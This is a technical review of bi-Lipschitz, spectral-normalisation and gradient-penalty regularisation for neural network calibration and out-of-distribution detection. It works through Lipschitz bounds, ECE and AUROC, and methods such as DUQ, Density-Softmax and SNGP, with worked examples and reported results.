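# Bi-Lipschitz weight regularisation compared with spectral, orthogonal and gradient-penalty methods for calibration and out-of-distribution detection

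## Background: Lipschitz bounds, calibration and out-of-distribution detection

Bi-Lipschitz weight regularisation trains a neural network to roughly preserve the distances between its inputs. It adds a term to the training loss that grows when a layer stretches or shrinks distances by more than a set amount. Researchers use it, and three older techniques with a similar purpose, to improve a model's uncertainty estimates. They want the model's confidence to match how often it is right, and its uncertainty to be high on inputs unlike the training data.

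The standard way to get good uncertainty estimates is a deep ensemble, which trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their predictions. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describe it as the field's gold standard. However, an ensemble of five networks, a common choice, takes five times as much compute to train and run as one network. Deterministic uncertainty methods are designed to approach the quality of an ensemble with a single pass through one network. Most of them judge how unfamiliar an input is by measuring distances inside the network, so those distances must reflect how different the inputs are.

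### Lipschitz and bi-Lipschitz maps

A function f is Lipschitz continuous if some number L satisfies

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L·‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y.

The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between any two inputs. The function 3x has constant 3. The function x² has none on the whole number line, because its slope grows without limit. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that, for a differentiable function with a single output on a convex domain, the constant is the steepest slope, or the largest norm the gradient reaches in that domain.

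An upper limit on stretching still allows a function that sends every input to the same point. A bi-Lipschitz map has a floor as well:

L₁·d(x, y) ≤ d(h(x), h(y)) ≤ L₂·d(x, y), with 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂.

Here d measures distance and h is the feature extractor, the part of the network that turns an input into the vector of features from which the output layer predicts. In *Distance-informed Neural Processes*, Venkataramanan and Denzler (2025) write that the upper bound prevents over-sensitivity, where a tiny change to the input moves the features a long way, and the lower bound prevents feature collapse, where distinct inputs land on nearly the same features. When both constants equal one, h preserves distances exactly.

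The bi-Lipschitz condition depends on how distance between inputs is measured. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, state it for a meaningful distance, such as the similarity in meaning of two sentences. They argue that a bi-Lipschitz network will usually preserve something of that kind, since the upper bound damps meaningless pixel noise and the lower bound keeps real differences visible. This is a plausibility argument. The techniques control ordinary Euclidean distance, and the inequality doesn't ensure that this distance reflects what images show. For example, two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel.

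### How layers stretch and shrink

A basic layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a bias b and applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation. The bias cancels when one compares two inputs x and y, because (Wx + b) − (Wy + b) = W(x − y). Before the activation, the layer can therefore change the distance between two inputs only as much as W can change the length of a vector.

Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions, called its principal directions, and scales each by a factor called a singular value. For example, a 2×2 matrix with 3 and 0.5 on its diagonal turns a unit step along the first axis into a step of length 3 and a unit step along the second into one of length 0.5. A unit step in any other direction ends up with a length between 0.5 and 3. The largest singular value, called the spectral norm, is therefore the layer's upper factor. The smallest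 is its lower factor, as long as the layer does not reduce the number of dimensions.

A convolution is also a linear map, so it has singular values, but its full matrix is far too large to write out. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) estimates its spectral norm by repeatedly passing a vector forwards and backwards through the layer. As a shortcut, earlier work had reshaped the kernel into a small matrix and taken the spectral norm of that. Gouk and colleagues found that the two calculations gave very different results on random kernels.

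Bounds multiply from layer to layer. If f stretches distances by at most a, and g by at most b, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ b·‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ a·b·‖x − y‖.

The lower factors multiply in the same way, with the inequalities reversed. Small deviations from 1 in each layer therefore compound with depth. If ten layers have singular values between 0.5 and 1.5, the product rule guarantees only that the whole stack shrinks distances to no less than about 0.001 of their original size and stretches them by a factor of no more than about 58.

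The true behaviour of the network usually lies well inside that range. The network reaches the upper product only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most, and every activation passes it on at full slope. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give an extreme case built from ReLU, the activation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Let y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y). Since y is never negative, z is always zero and the true constant is 0, but the product rule gives 1,000,000. They also point out that multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number can make the product arbitrarily large without changing what the network computes. In the published cases they cite, the product overshoots by factors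 from 100 to more than 10²⁰.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so it is impractical for large networks. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) instead use the steepest slope found at the training samples as a lower estimate and the product of spectral norms as an upper estimate. For a small classifier on two-dimensional data, these estimates were 136 and 389, and a dense search over a million points gave 144. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, trained on the ImageNet photographs, the gap was about 40 orders of magnitude. Khromov and Singh think the sample-based estimate is much closer to the true constant. The two-dimensional case supports this, though no one can run the dense search on ImageNet.

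A loose Lipschitz bound can still be useful to train against. Kuang and colleagues trained against one using an activation made of paired sines and cosines, which removes some of the causes of looseness. They reached a lower classification loss than several more elaborate Lipschitz methods at most of the limits they tried. But we can learn very little from the product bound about how far an ordinary network, trained without such control, stretches its inputs.

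### Activations, pooling and lost dimensions

The upper bound in the condition is easy to satisfy outside the weight matrices. ReLU and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small group, have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the sigmoid has a constant of 1/4. The softmax, which turns a classifier's raw outputs into probabilities, has a constant of 1/2. Luo and colleagues prove this value and correct the figure of 1 given in earlier papers, including one by Gouk and colleagues.

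A positive lower factor is harder to guarantee. ReLU maps −1 and −5 to the same zero, so its lower factor is zero, and max pooling merges any two inputs that differ only in the values it drops. Venkataramanan and Denzler therefore call for activations such as Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive slope that is also its lower factor. They also list ELU and Softplus, whose slopes are always positive but approach zero for very negative inputs, so these two have a positive lower factor only over a bounded range.

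Reducing the dimension does more damage because it can send distant points to the same place. For example, the map that keeps only the first coordinate of a point in the plane sends both (0, 0) and (0, 100) to 0. Any matrix with fewer rows than columns sends some directions to zero, and this may not show in its singular values. Luo and colleagues work through the case of a wide matrix whose rows are perpendicular and of length one. If it has m rows and n columns, it has m singular values as usually listed, all equal to one. It preserves lengths along m directions and sends the other n − m to zero.

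In *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove that no function from n-dimensional space to a space of fewer dimensions, even a nonlinear one, is bi-Lipschitz. Nearly every image classifier reduces dimension in this way. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers. If a network maps it to 512 features, then at every image there are at least 2,560 independent directions in which a very small step leaves the features almost unchanged. Smith and colleagues use these directions to find pairs of images that are far apart but have nearly the same features. They take a short step in one of the directions, recompute the directions at the new point, and step again without doubling back. Over a path of fixed total length, halving the step size roughly halves the change in the features, so the features of the two images can be made arbitrarily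 close.

Liu and colleagues, however, note that a mapping can approximately preserve distances even when it greatly reduces dimension. This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns the whole input space, because natural images fill only a thin part of that space. A network might preserve distances within that part while collapsing directions that lead out of it. This would only partly help with detecting unfamiliar inputs, since some of them will lie outside the thin part.

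### Measuring calibration

A classifier's output layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The largest probability is the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a calibrated model is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.80.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, write it as

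ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N)·|acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where Bₘ is the m-th bin and N the number of predictions. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at confidence 0.95, of which 54 are correct, and 40 at confidence 0.70, of which 30 are correct. The accuracies are 0.90 and 0.75, and

ECE = 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.75 − 0.70| = 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05.

A lower ECE is better, and zero is a perfect score. The model in the example is overconfident in its surest predictions and underconfident in the others. If all 100 predictions are placed in a single bin, these errors nearly cancel. Accuracy is then 0.84 and average confidence 0.85, so the ECE drops to 0.01. This sensitivity to binning, which Gillis and Trappenberg warn about, is a reason to be careful with small differences in ECE between papers. A low ECE also does not make a model useful. Liu and colleagues observe that a predictor can ignore its input,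 guess according to the overall frequency of each label, and still be perfectly calibrated.

The standard fix for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits of a trained network by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax, with T chosen to give the best fit on held-out data. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found it to be the simplest of the methods they tried and often the most effective. With logits of 4, 2 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 0.87 at T = 1 and 0.67 at T = 2. Dividing by T keeps the order of the classes, and therefore the accuracy, the same. It also divides the network's Lipschitz constant by T, a link that Chiron and colleagues build on. Because T moves every confidence in the same direction, no single value could fully correct the example above, where one group needs lower confidence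 and the other needs higher. Temperature scaling also doesn't help a network recognise unfamiliar inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that a model calibrated on familiar data can remain confidently wrong when the data change.

In regression, the model predicts a number and a spread around it. Kuleshov and colleagues (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, call such a model calibrated if its 90% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time, and so on for every other level. An ECE for regression averages, over a set of levels, the gap between the stated level and the share of outcomes the intervals contain. If the 80% intervals contain 70 of 100 outcomes and the 50% intervals contain 45, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and their average is 0.075.

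### Measuring out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection uses an uncertainty score to distinguish inputs unlike the training data from in-distribution inputs. To test it, researchers train a model on one dataset, then mix that dataset's test images with images from a second dataset that shares no classes with the first. A good score is higher on images from the second dataset.

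The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures how well the score separates the two groups over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. If three in-distribution inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and two OOD inputs score 0.4 and 0.8, the OOD input has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A random score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1.

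Computing the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) requires choosing either the in-distribution or the out-of-distribution inputs as the positive class. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are positive, and recall is the share of positive inputs that are flagged. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. The benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (2022) treats in-distribution inputs as positive, while *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark, reports AUPR both ways. With 1,000 in-distribution and 9,000 out-of-distribution inputs, a random score has an AUPR of about 0.9 if the out-of-distribution inputs are positive and about 0.1 if the in-distribution inputs are. AUPR values are therefore comparable only when they are computed on the same pair of datasets, in the same proportions and with the same positive class.

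Results also depend on how much the out-of-distribution (OOD) data differ from the training data. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data but show slightly different things, while far-OOD inputs differ in subject and usually in style. For a model trained on ImageNet, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) classifies the photographs in NINCO, a dataset chosen to contain no ImageNet classes, as near-OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers and textures as far-OOD. Near-OOD detection is harder because the images have so much in common with the training data.

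### Feature collapse and distance-based outputs

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the model assigns more probability to the correct labels of its training examples. The loss depends only on how well the features separate the training classes. If two classes differ only in the first coordinate of the input, a feature extractor can reach a minimal loss by keeping that coordinate and discarding the rest. A new input with an ordinary first coordinate and an abnormal second one then has the same features as a training example, so no output layer can distinguish the two. Accuracy does not reveal this collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) illustrates this on two interleaved half-moons, where networks with and without collapsed features classify the test points equally well.

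Liu and colleagues point out that the ordinary output layer is also at fault, because its confidence depends on the features' distance from the boundary between classes rather than their distance from the training data. In a two-class model, a logit difference of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88. If the features move ten times as far from the boundary, where there may be no training data, the difference becomes 20 and the confidence is almost 1.

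A model is distance aware if its uncertainty grows with an input's distance from the training data. Liu and colleagues argue for this property by asking which prediction has the smallest worst-case loss, given that the correct labels outside the training domain are unknown. The best prediction by this criterion is a mixture of the model's own prediction, weighted by the probability that the input belongs to the training domain, and a uniform distribution over all classes, which gets the remaining weight. To compute this mixture, a model needs some measure of how far the input is from its training data.

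Their approach to distance awareness combines a feature extractor that preserves distances with an output layer that turns distance between features into uncertainty. The output layer is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which a formula called a kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two points correlate. The kernel is exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between the two feature vectors. The variance of the prediction is small near the training data and rises towards 1 farther away, as the correlation falls towards 0. With a single training point and no noise, the variance is 1 − exp(−r²), which is 0 at the point itself, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2.

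In the same example, suppose an input lies at distance 20 from the training point. If the lower Lipschitz bound L₁ is 0.1, the features of the two points are at least 2 apart and the variance is at least 0.98. Without a lower bound, the features may coincide and the variance may be 0, as if the input were the training point itself. If the upper bound L₂ is as large as 50, a harmless change of length 0.1 can move the features by 5 and make a familiar input appear out-of-distribution.

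Other output layers work on the same principle. Gillis and Trappenberg describe one that applies a kernel to the distance between an input's features and a central point for each class, and another that fits a probability density to the training features and treats low density as a sign of unfamiliarity. All of them depend on the feature extractor to map unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones.

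Four techniques aim at such a feature extractor. A two-sided gradient penalty adds a loss term that penalises the norm of the output's gradient with respect to the input for being above or below a target. Spectral normalisation rescales each weight matrix during training to keep its spectral norm at or below a chosen bound. It relies on residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, for the lower bound. A related method, spectral norm regularisation, penalises large spectral norms without enforcing a bound. Orthogonal regularisation adds a loss term that pushes all the singular values of a weight matrix towards one. Bi-Lipschitz weight regularisation, which Venkataramanan and Denzler use for networks without residual connections, adds a loss term that is zero while a layer's singular values lie between a lower and an upper bound and grows once they leave that range.

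## Two-sided gradient penalty: deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ)

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) is a classifier whose outputs can be low for every class, which marks an input as unfamiliar. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) built it in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* by combining a two-sided gradient penalty with an output layer that measures distances between features. They added the penalty to prevent feature collapse, a term they coined.

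### Centroids and kernel values

DUQ has an ordinary feature extractor, such as a residual network, but no softmax. Each class c has a learned weight matrix W_c and a centroid e_c, a point that marks the typical position of the class. For an input x with features f(x), the output for class c is

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)),

where n is the number of coordinates of the centroid and σ, the length scale, sets how quickly the output falls with distance. Let r be the distance to the centroid divided by √n. With σ = 0.1, the value used for the image experiments, the output is 1 at r = 0, 0.61 at r = 0.1 and 0.01 at r = 0.3.

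The model predicts the class with the highest output and uses that output as its uncertainty score, since a low value means that even the nearest centroid is far from the input. DUQ's outputs have no fixed sum, so they can all be low when an input fits none of the classes. Softmax probabilities always sum to one, so a softmax classifier can signal such an input only by spreading its probability evenly, and ordinary training does not make it do this on unfamiliar inputs.

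The training loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It adds −log K_c for the correct class and −log(1 − K_c) for each of the others, which pulls the features towards the correct centroid and away from the rest. Each centroid is a running average of the vectors W_c f(x) from its class, with 99% to 99.9% of the weight on past batches. This kind of model is called a radial basis function network. LeCun and colleagues combined it with a convolutional network in 1998, but researchers soon switched to softmax because the centroids were unstable and the gradients vanished. DUQ's loss and running average solved both problems. On FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, DUQ without a gradient penalty matched the 92.4% accuracy of a softmax network of the same design.

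### The penalty and its origins

Nothing in this loss concerns inputs away from the training data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues therefore add the term

λ·(‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)²,

where ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input and λ is the weight of the penalty. The one-sided version is

λ·max(0, ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1).

If the squared norm of the gradient is 4, the two-sided penalty is 9λ and the one-sided penalty is 3λ. If it is 0.25, the two-sided penalty is 0.56λ and the one-sided penalty is zero, so only the two-sided penalty discourages functions that are too flat.

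Drucker and Le Cun introduced gradient penalties in 1992 under the name double backpropagation, pushing the gradient towards zero to help networks generalise. Training requires differentiating twice, first to find the gradient with respect to the input and then to find how that gradient depends on the weights. DUQ's target of one comes from Wasserstein GANs, image generators that learn by competing with a second network, the critic, whose Lipschitz constant must not exceed one. In 2017 Gulrajani and colleagues enforced this limit with a gradient penalty instead of clipping the critic's weights. Their theory required penalising only gradient norms above one, but they got better results with the two-sided penalty.

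Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that later studies of Wasserstein GANs favoured the one-sided penalty. Unlike a GAN's critic, DUQ needs the lower limit to prevent feature collapse, which an upper limit alone permits and which can even help accuracy.

The DUQ paper illustrates the difference on two moons, a toy dataset of two interleaved half-moons, with 1,000 training points and a network of three small layers. With the two-sided penalty, DUQ was certain on the moons and uncertain everywhere else, including the gap between them. With no penalty or a one-sided penalty, it was also certain far from the data. An ensemble was uncertain only along a diagonal line between the classes, because its members had all learned nearly the same boundary. The result is striking, but it consists of pictures of a two-dimensional problem, where the penalty controls a much larger share of the directions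 than it does for images.

### What the penalty leaves unconstrained

The penalty acts only at the inputs in each training batch. It limits the slope there and, approximately, in a small region around each one. Out-of-distribution inputs may lie well outside those regions.

Even at a training input, the penalty constrains the gradient of only a single number. For example, the map that keeps only the first coordinate of a point in the plane has a gradient of norm one everywhere, so its two-sided penalty is zero even though it collapses all points that share that coordinate. A CIFAR-10 image is a 32 by 32 colour photograph with 3,072 input values. At each image, the sum of the outputs has one direction of steepest change and zero slope in the 3,071 perpendicular directions, whatever the value of λ. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of the lower side speculative and acknowledge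 that, mathematically, the features could still collapse.

The penalty also constrains the feature extractor only indirectly, because by the chain rule the gradient combines the slope of the kernel with the slope of the features. With one class, one feature and σ = 0.1, the kernel has a slope of about 1 at a distance of 0.01 from the centroid, so the features need a slope of about 1 to reach the target gradient of 1. At a distance of 0.02, the kernel's slope is about 2 and the features need a slope of only about 0.5. At the centroid itself the kernel is flat, so no feature extractor can reach the target. With several classes, one output can also rise while another falls, which leaves their sum unchanged.

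Van Amersfoort and colleagues penalised the gradient of the summed output because this gave better results than penalising the gradient of the features or of the vector of separate outputs. The summed output has only one gradient to compute. For a function with many outputs, the full matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, takes a lot of computation, so they estimated its size from random projections. The estimates worked on two moons but were too noisy for larger datasets. They also tried a reversible network, which cannot map two inputs to the same output. It did well on two moons, but they could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty from it on images, and they concluded that reducing the dimension is an important part of why these models work.

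### The experiments of 2020

Van Amersfoort and colleagues expected the penalty to reduce accuracy somewhat, because a model that must respond to every change in its input also responds to irrelevant ones. They give the example of a medical classifier with an input that doesn't affect the diagnosis. The training labels do not show whether this input is a measurement of the patient, in which case the model should flag extreme values, or something like the temperature on a distant planet, which the model is right to ignore.

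In the first image experiment, a network with three convolutional layers was trained on FashionMNIST and tested on whether its uncertainty separated clothing from the handwritten digits of MNIST. The value of λ was chosen by measuring detection on a third dataset, the letters of NotMNIST, so that MNIST was not used for tuning. The table gives averages over five runs.

| λ | Accuracy | AUROC, NotMNIST | AUROC, MNIST |
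|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| 0.05 | 92.4% | 0.946 | 0.955 |
| 0.2 | 92.2% | 0.945 | 0.944 |
| 0.5 | 92.0% | 0.946 | 0.932 |
| 1.0 | 91.9% | 0.945 | 0.934 |

A softmax network of the same design had an AUROC of 0.843 on MNIST, and an ensemble of five had 0.861. DUQ scored much higher than both, but nearly all of this lead remained without the gradient penalty (λ = 0), so it came from the centroids and the kernel. The best penalty weight added 0.007, about one standard deviation between runs, and weights of 0.2 or more lowered the AUROC. NotMNIST was also little help in choosing λ, since its scores were the same at 0.05 and 0.5, while the MNIST scores differed by 0.023.

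The penalty mattered more in the second experiment, which trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, as the out-of-distribution data. Without the penalty, DUQ had an AUROC of 0.861, below the 0.906 of an ordinary softmax network. With λ = 0.5 it reached 0.927, against 0.933 for an ensemble of five, but accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 classes are so varied that the loss makes the network collapse very different images onto one centroid. This would explain why the penalty helped here and hardly at all on FashionMNIST, but they did not measure collapse in either network.

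For CIFAR-10, λ was chosen without out-of-distribution data, by measuring how well the uncertainty score separated correct from incorrect predictions on held-out CIFAR-10 images. This is more practical than tuning on such data, because a developer rarely knows what unfamiliar inputs a model will receive.

### Cost, and what later tests found

On one graphics card, a pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 21 seconds for a softmax network, 27 for DUQ without the penalty and 103 for DUQ with it. An ensemble of five networks took 105 seconds, so DUQ with the penalty saved almost no training time. But at prediction time it was only 25% slower than a single network and about four times as fast as the ensemble.

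A year later, most of the same researchers replaced the gradient penalty with spectral normalisation and residual connections in a model named DUE, described in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021). They explain that the penalty is slow and only a soft constraint, and that both its effect and the stability of training depend heavily on λ. DUQ's binary cross-entropy loss also does not extend to regression. When they reran DUQ on a Wide ResNet, a larger network, it took 3.5 times as long to train as the ordinary version and was less accurate, at 94.9% against 96.2%. Its AUROC on SVHN was 0.940 against 0.932, a difference within the standard errors and much smaller than DUQ's advantage over the weaker baseline in 2020.

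The paper that introduced DUQ did not measure its calibration and left a calibrated version to future work. *Density-Softmax* (Bui and Liu, 2024) reports DUQ's ECE as a baseline. It was 0.034 on CIFAR-10, against 0.023 for an ordinary network, and 0.119 on CIFAR-100, against 0.086. DUQ was also less accurate on both datasets. Its higher calibration error is not surprising, since its loss fits each output separately and its penalty concerns slopes rather than the match between confidence and accuracy.

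They also point to a memory problem. DUQ has a separate weight matrix for each class, and if the centroids are as long as the feature vector, the size of each matrix grows with the square of the number of features. DUQ had 40.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and 77.6 million on CIFAR-100, while the ordinary network had about 36.5 million on both. For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and the 2,048 features of a ResNet50, these matrices alone would have about 4.2 billion parameters.

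Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) retested DUQ on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and λ = 0.5, as part of *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods. DUQ's AUROC was 0.857 on near-OOD images, against 0.872 for the ordinary network, and 0.902 on far-OOD images, against 0.912. The far-OOD difference is within the variation between runs, but the near-OOD difference is well outside it. Hofman and colleagues fixed λ in advance, so a better value might have closed the gap, but a method this sensitive to λ is hard to use on a new problem.

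### Density-Softmax: a gradient penalty for calibration

Bui and Liu use a gradient penalty in a model that does aim at calibration. They train it in three steps:

1. They train a feature extractor f and a classifier with cross-entropy plus the penalty λ(‖∇ₓf(x)‖ − 1)². Here the norm is the spectral norm of the Jacobian of the features.
2. They freeze the feature extractor and fit a normalising flow, a model of probability density, to the training features. They divide the density by its largest value on the training data to bring it into the range from 0 to 1.
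3. They retrain the classifier with its logits multiplied by this density.

Multiplying the logits by the density works like dividing them by a temperature that varies by input, so a density of 0.5 has the same effect as T = 2. With logits of 4, 2 and 0, a density of 0.1 lowers the probability of the top class from 0.87 to 0.40. As the density approaches zero, all three probabilities approach one third.

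This two-sided penalty does not provide a lower Lipschitz bound, because it pushes only the largest singular value of the Jacobian towards one and the others can be zero. Bui and Liu want only the upper bound, and they claim distance awareness for distances between features, not between inputs. They also offer a proof that multiplying by the density cannot raise the ECE of a network that is overconfident in every bin, but the proof does not rule out confidence falling too far. If accuracy is 0.80 and confidence drops from 0.85 to 0.50, the gap between them grows from 0.05 to 0.30. Only the experiments therefore support the claim of better calibration.

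On ImageNet, Density-Softmax had an accuracy of 77.5% and an ECE of 0.019, against 76.2% and 0.032 for an ordinary ResNet50. An ensemble did slightly better on both, with 77.9% and 0.017, but took more than twice as long per prediction. To see how much of the gain comes from the penalty, Bui and Liu varied λ on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images with blur, noise and other damage.

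| Model | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C | ECE, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.0% | 0.023 | 76.1% | 0.153 |
| Density-Softmax, λ = 0 | 96.1% | 0.015 | 77.0% | 0.086 |
| λ = 0.0001 | 96.0% | 0.010 | 79.2% | 0.060 |
| λ = 0.01 | 95.6% | 0.009 | 79.7% | 0.047 |
| λ = 1 | 95.0% | 0.015 | 80.0% | 0.039 |

The density and the retrained classifier account for more than half of the improvement in ECE on both datasets. The penalty improves ECE further, most clearly on the damaged images, where ECE keeps falling as λ increases. On clean images, a large λ lowers accuracy by a percentage point and does not improve ECE over λ = 0. Bui and Liu chose λ = 0.0001 as the best balance.

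The network probably doesn't come near the Lipschitz constant of one that the penalty is meant to enforce. Using an approximate method, Bui and Liu estimated an upper bound on the constant of about 4.5 million without the penalty and 2.8 million with it. Such bounds can be far larger than the true constant, so the second figure doesn't prove that the constraint failed, but no one has shown that it holds. The better calibration may come from a smoother function near the training data rather than from a global bound.

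The penalty also slows training and increases memory use, and Bui and Liu name avoiding the Jacobian as a goal for future work. Their regression version, *Density-Regression* (2024), keeps the three training steps but omits the gradient penalty.

A newer proposal, *DREG* (2026), reduces the computation by working layer by layer. It penalises a combination of the activation's slope and the norms of the rows of each weight matrix. Both are available from the ordinary forward pass, so training doesn't first have to differentiate with respect to the input. But DREG is a general-purpose regulariser that acts on each layer's sensitivity, and small row norms don't stop a layer from mapping different inputs to the same output.

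## Spectral normalisation with residual connections: SNGP, DUE and DDU

Spectral normalisation rescales a layer's weight matrix during training so that the layer cannot stretch distances by more than a chosen factor. This limit holds for every input and adds little computation to training, whereas a gradient penalty acts only at the training inputs. In a network with residual connections, the same limit can also keep distances from shrinking by more than a certain factor. Liu and colleagues say that a two-sided gradient penalty is poorly suited to such networks. Pushing the slope of a residual block x + g(x) towards one can push g towards zero, so that the block just passes on its input.

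The uncertainty methods SNGP, DUE and DDU all combine spectral normalisation with residual connections. Their feature extractors are nearly the same, and they differ mainly in the output layer.

### Power iteration and rescaling

Computing every singular value of every layer at each training step would be slow. Spectral normalisation needs only the largest one, which it estimates by power iteration:

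1. Take a random vector v of length one.
2. Multiply v by W and then by the transpose of W, and rescale the result to length one.
3. Use the length of Wv as the estimate λ̂ of the spectral norm, or repeat step 2 for a better estimate.

Each round multiplies the part of v along each principal direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction with the largest value soon dominates. For example, if W has 3 and 0.5 on its diagonal and v starts with equal parts along both axes, then after one round the first part is 36 times the second, and the length of Wv is 2.999. Convergence is slower when the two largest singular values are close together. But the weights change little between training steps, so implementations start each step from the previous v. Liu and colleagues found one round per step sufficient.

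The method then replaces W by c·W/λ̂ if λ̂ is larger than the bound c, and otherwise leaves W unchanged. With c = 0.9, it multiplies the example matrix by 0.3, which gives singular values of 0.9 and 0.15. The estimate λ̂ never exceeds the true spectral norm, so the rescaled matrix can have a spectral norm slightly above c.

Miyato and colleagues introduced spectral normalisation in 2018 to stabilise GANs, a type of image generator. DUQ's gradient penalty also came from work on GANs. A year earlier, Yoshida and Miyato had proposed spectral norm regularisation, which adds (λ/2)·Σ σ(W)² to the loss, where σ(W) is the spectral norm of a layer, the sum is over layers, and λ is the weight of the penalty. This sets no fixed limit on each norm, which settles where the penalty balances the rest of the loss. The penalty also pushes down norms that are already small, whereas normalisation leaves a matrix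 unchanged if its norm is below c. In the example, a training step on the penalty lowers the 3 and leaves the 0.5 unchanged, while normalisation shrinks both.

### The lower bound from the residual connection

Normalisation alone therefore does not prevent feature collapse and can make it worse. In the example, it reduced the layer's lower factor from 0.5 to 0.15.

The residual connection changes this. Consider a block f(x) = x + g(x), where g has a Lipschitz constant of at most c and c is below one. For two inputs x and y,

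f(x) − f(y) = (x − y) + (g(x) − g(y)).

The second bracket has a length of at most c·‖x − y‖. It can lengthen the first bracket by that amount at most, or shorten it by that amount at most, so

(1 − c)·‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 + c)·‖x − y‖.

The residual branch g cannot completely cancel the shortcut. The lower factor of 1 − c cannot be improved either, since g(x) = −cx gives f(x) = (1 − c)x. Smith and colleagues give a lower factor of 1/(1 + c) in an appendix, but this example rules it out.

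Over L blocks, where L now counts blocks, the factors multiply to (1 − c)ᴸ and (1 + c)ᴸ. Liu and colleagues justify their method with this result, which they adapted from Bartlett and colleagues. Their two-dimensional experiments used a network of 12 blocks. For L = 12 and c = 0.9, the lower factor is 10⁻¹² and the upper factor is about 2,200. Two inputs at distance 1 could then have features only 10⁻¹² apart, which is less than the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic for features of size one. The network is still technically bi-Lipschitz, but the guarantee has no practical value.

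A smaller c gives a much better guarantee. With c = 0.1, the factors for 12 blocks are 0.28 and 3.1. But each block can then change its input only slightly. Liu and colleagues warn that a small c may shrink the block to the identity, which limits the range of functions the network can represent.

### Bounds above one, convolutions and batch normalisation

In image models, researchers usually set c above one. Liu and colleagues used 6 for a Wide ResNet, as did Hofman and colleagues in their benchmark of November 2026. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used 3 for DUE. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which extends DDU to features from intermediate layers, also uses 3.

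When c is one or more, the proof gives no lower bound, because 1 − c is zero or negative. For example, g(x) = −x has a Lipschitz constant of exactly one, and a block with this g maps every input to zero. Each Wide ResNet block also has two convolutions in a row, so if each convolution has a norm of 6, g could stretch distances by a factor of 36.

These values were chosen to preserve accuracy. Liu and colleagues recommend trying 0.9, 1, 2 and so on, and keeping the smallest c at which the model still predicts as well as the original network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose 3 in much the same way. For BERT, a language model, Liu and colleagues used a bound below one, 0.95, but only on a single dense layer after the main blocks, because they judged that the pre-trained blocks already preserved distances. That layer has no residual connection, so the proof does not apply there either.

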